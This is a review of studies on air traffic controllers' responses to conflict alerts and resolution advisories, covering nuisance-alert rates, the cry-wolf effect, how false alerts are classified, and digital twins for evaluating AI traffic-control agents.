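The FAA studied those responses after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from five centres that handle traffic between airports and 17 facilities that handle traffic near airports. Analysts listened to radio and telephone recordings from the five minutes before and after each alert and noted when the controller acted.

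Controllers made no recorded response to 62% of the alerts at the five centres and 44% of those near airports. None of these cases led to an official error. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, meaning that they followed the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information.

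That range matches the combined share of alerts that had no response and alerts that came after the controller had acted. For the five centres, 62% of alerts had no response, and 67% of the remaining 38% came after the controller had acted, for a total of about 87%. Only about 13 alerts in 100 came before the controller's response and so could have prompted it.

A nuisance alert in this sense can be an accurate forecast. If a controller has just told a pilot to turn, the software may correctly warn that the aircraft's current course leads to a conflict. The alert is useless to the controller, but it would be unfair to count it as a wrong prediction.

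The study may overstate how common nuisance alerts are across a whole day, because Allendoerfer and colleagues mainly chose the hours and areas with the most alerts. Controllers sitting side by side can also agree on a solution without using the radio or telephone, so they may have responded to some alerts that have no recorded response.

Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *PASS Final report*, found nearly the opposite timing in 180 incidents they analysed for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. On average, controllers gave their first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert, and only a small proportion acted before it. Controllers did not react to 14% of the alerts.

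The choice of cases probably explains much of this difference. Aveneau and colleagues warn that the European incidents were more serious than usual because they came largely from official reports. A controller who resolves a conflict early seldom has anything to report. A response model fitted to incident reports would therefore exaggerate how often alerts prompt controllers to act. A model fitted to the American sample would show few responses that an alert could have caused, because most of those alerts needed no response or came too late to prompt one.

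### Looking for a cry-wolf effect

People who hear many unnecessary alarms may start to ignore them, or respond more slowly to real ones. Allendoerfer and colleagues feared this cry-wolf effect among controllers. They mention an accident investigation that found someone at an FAA facility had muffled the low-altitude warning speaker with paper and masking tape.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to test whether false alerts had taught controllers to ignore the system. They judged 47% of the alerts false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert, as they had in the FAA's voice recordings.

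This is reasonable evidence against a large cry-wolf effect at those facilities. But a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a small effect, and the facilities probably also differed in traffic and working habits. Controllers who find most conflicts on their own have little reason to wait for an alert, so losing trust in alerts may hardly change what they do. The result might not hold for an operator who has no other way to detect the danger.

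*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of traffic in the upper airspace of West Africa. It warns that controllers may start to ignore alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. Controllers in that airspace use other tools to anticipate conflicts too, including a flight-plan probe.

### Deciding which alerts were false

Suppose a controller tells a pilot to descend, and a conflict alert sounds 15 seconds later while the aircraft is still level. The aircraft then descends and no conflict occurs. Whether the alert counts as false depends on the rule for classifying averted conflicts.

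In *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, Tang treats an alert that no loss of separation follows as valid only if a controller or pilot acted to prevent the conflict. The action must fall between 20 seconds before the software first detected the conflict and 10 seconds after it last did, and Tang examines the aircraft's paths to check that the action prevented the conflict. Otherwise, the alert is false. An instruction given 30 seconds before the first detection would not count, even if it kept the aircraft apart.

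| Study | Treatment of the controller's action | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bilimoria and colleagues | Shifts flights so that no controller responds to the conflict | The case cannot arise |
| Allendoerfer and colleagues | Compares the time of the instruction with the time of the alert | Nuisance |
| Tang | Looks for an action within the time limit and checks its effect | Valid, if the descent prevented the conflict |
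| Aveneau and colleagues, in simulations | Rate each conflict by how close the aircraft would have come if nobody had intervened | Depends on how close that was and what the alert is for |

Wickens and colleagues worked from radar tracks, which would show an aircraft's descent but not the controller's instruction or the reason for it. If the aircraft kept the required separation, an analyst can call a conflict alert true only by estimating where they would have flown without the instruction.

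These rules can give the same software very different scores. Suppose that of 100 alerts, 5 end in a loss of separation, 55 concern conflicts that controllers prevent, and 40 concern aircraft that would have stayed separated without intervention. Counting only the 5 losses of separation as correct alerts gives a false-alert rate of 95%. Counting the prevented conflicts as correct too lowers the rate to 40%. If controllers had acted before the alert in 45 of the 55 prevented conflicts, those 45 alerts would join the 40 as nuisance alerts, for a nuisance rate of 85%.

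The prototype in Tang's paper adds information about planned routes and altitudes, and 8% of its alerts about losses of standard separation were false. This figure comes from 12 simulated sessions in which recently retired controllers handled traffic into Los Angeles. The researchers could record every intervention, which made averted conflicts easier to identify than in real traffic. However, the sessions contained far more conflicts than normal, partly by design, which lowers the share of alerts that are false.

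Tang also ran real traffic from Southern California and Dallas through the prototype and found that 85% of the existing system's alerts were false. The prototype avoided them. But the two percentages come from different traffic and different types of alert, so they don't show that the prototype makes about a tenth as many errors. The real recordings also lacked the controllers' instructions, so Tang had to judge those alerts from the aircraft's paths.

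### Advice on how to resolve a conflict

An alert leaves the controller to find a solution, while a resolution advisory proposes one, such as a turn or a different altitude. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) tested such advisories with twelve working controllers, who handled simulated traffic over Kansas in pairs. During each 50-minute session, traffic rose from a third of the normal alert level for the airspace to one and a half times that level. In each pair, the radar controller did most of the talking to pilots, and an associate assisted.

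When a controller clicked on an aircraft's altitude, speed or heading, a menu coloured each possible value to show whether it would cause a conflict. Every session included this menu, so even the comparison condition had action-conditional forecasts. The advisory system added a recommended solution, and another menu ranked options for both aircraft in a conflict. For example, it might rank a slight right turn for one aircraft above a descent for the other. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding advice to action-conditional forecasts.

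Some recommendations had two steps, such as levelling off at 39,000 feet and resuming the climb six minutes later. The forecast for such a plan holds only if the controller gives the second clearance on time, and a busy controller might forget. The designers added a reminder of the remaining step to the aircraft's label on the screen. Grid displays could do the same for remedies that need a follow-up action.

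To find out which conflicts the controllers had prevented, Hah and colleagues ran the same traffic without any controller. They ran it again with a former controller who made the routine climbs and descents but did nothing to keep aircraft apart. Across the two runs, 26 pairs of aircraft lost separation, 22 of them in both. The researchers could then look up what happened to those pairs in each session:

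| | No advice | Advice for the associate | Advice for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected conflicts that reached an urgent level | 62% | 24% | 23% |
| Average minutes from first handoff request to first change of path | 10.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Average minutes left before the expected conflict when controllers made their last change to resolve it | 6.4 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

A conflict was "urgent" if the software predicted that the aircraft would come within 6 nautical miles of each other in less than 6 minutes. A handoff request is an offer from a neighbouring controller to pass on an aircraft. The last two rows cover only the 22 conflicts that occurred in both runs. With advice, controllers acted at least about two minutes earlier, and far fewer conflicts became urgent. Giving the advice to both controllers had no clear advantage over giving it only to the associate.

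The advice made no detectable difference to the controllers' ratings of their workload, the time and distance that aircraft flew, or the total number of commands. Controllers in neighbouring areas talked to each other about as much with the advice as without it. Controllers received somewhat fewer short-range conflict alerts with advice, but the difference could be due to chance. Four expected conflicts ended in a loss of separation, two without advice and two when only the associate had it. That is too few to show whether the advice made traffic safer.

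Controllers rejected some of the system's recommendations. Westbound flights normally use even-numbered altitudes, in thousands of feet, and eastbound flights odd-numbered ones, but the system did not apply this convention. When it ranked a wrong altitude first, controllers chose another. In one example, this took 32 seconds, about 20 more than accepting a suitable recommendation would have. A response model in which controllers always take the top-ranked option would have been wrong in these cases, and correcting the recommendations would change how controllers respond.

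All twelve controllers found the advice useful, although some found it less useful when they were very busy. They also said they had too little training with it. Every test session used the same traffic with different call signs, so controllers may have recognised some conflicts. The researchers varied the order of the conditions to limit such effects. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that the advice led these controllers to act sooner, but much weaker evidence about how they would use it after months of practice.

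Fewer urgent warnings in a log could mean either that controllers resolved more conflicts early or that they faced fewer conflicts, an ambiguity that also arises with averted overloads on a grid. Hah and colleagues could tell which was true because they had also simulated the same traffic with nobody keeping the aircraft apart, which is impossible with real flights.

### AI agents and digital twins

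Recent research has moved towards AI agents that direct traffic themselves. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no operational system automates controllers' decisions. They consider Eurocontrol's ARGOS prototype the closest, but it was not yet in use and relied on hand-written rules instead of recent AI methods.

British researchers are developing such agents in Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its main tool is a digital twin, a simulated copy of the airspace and its traffic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) presents the twin as a place to train and evaluate agents. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes the project's method of assessing agents, which was inspired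 by the basic course for trainee controllers. Planned features include following live traffic and using machine learning to predict the range of paths an aircraft might take.

In these aims, the AI has the role of a trainee controller. Assessing it this way can show whether it keeps aircraft apart, but not what a human controller would do after reading its advice. To show that, the twin would need a model of the controller's response, or real controllers working with the advice.

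Other recent work gives the controller a larger role. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) presents a method designed around the controller and cites earlier research on why people may not accept automated advice. But designing advice that controllers are likely to accept is not the same as predicting how often they will accept it. The 2025 framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues also covers air traffic but does not describe a forecast of the operator's reaction.

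The older European project did model the response. Aveneau and colleagues generated realistic conflicts from patterns in radar recordings, simulated the alerts, and used separate models for how controllers and pilots respond. They could then compare how close the aircraft came with how close they would have come if nobody had intervened. They used this to compare alert settings, and found that what counts as a nuisance alert depends on whether an organisation wants alerts mainly to prevent collisions or also to protect the normal distance between aircraft.

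A digital twin could apply the same approach to advice by running each traffic situation without a controller, with a modelled controller who gets no advice, and with a modelled controller who gets advice. The first run would show which predicted conflicts would happen if nobody intervened, and comparing the other two would give an estimate of the advice's effect. But a path predictor trained on ordinary recordings would learn the turns and descents that controllers had ordered. The run without a controller would then include some of these manoeuvres, so the twin would underestimate how many conflicts controllers prevent.
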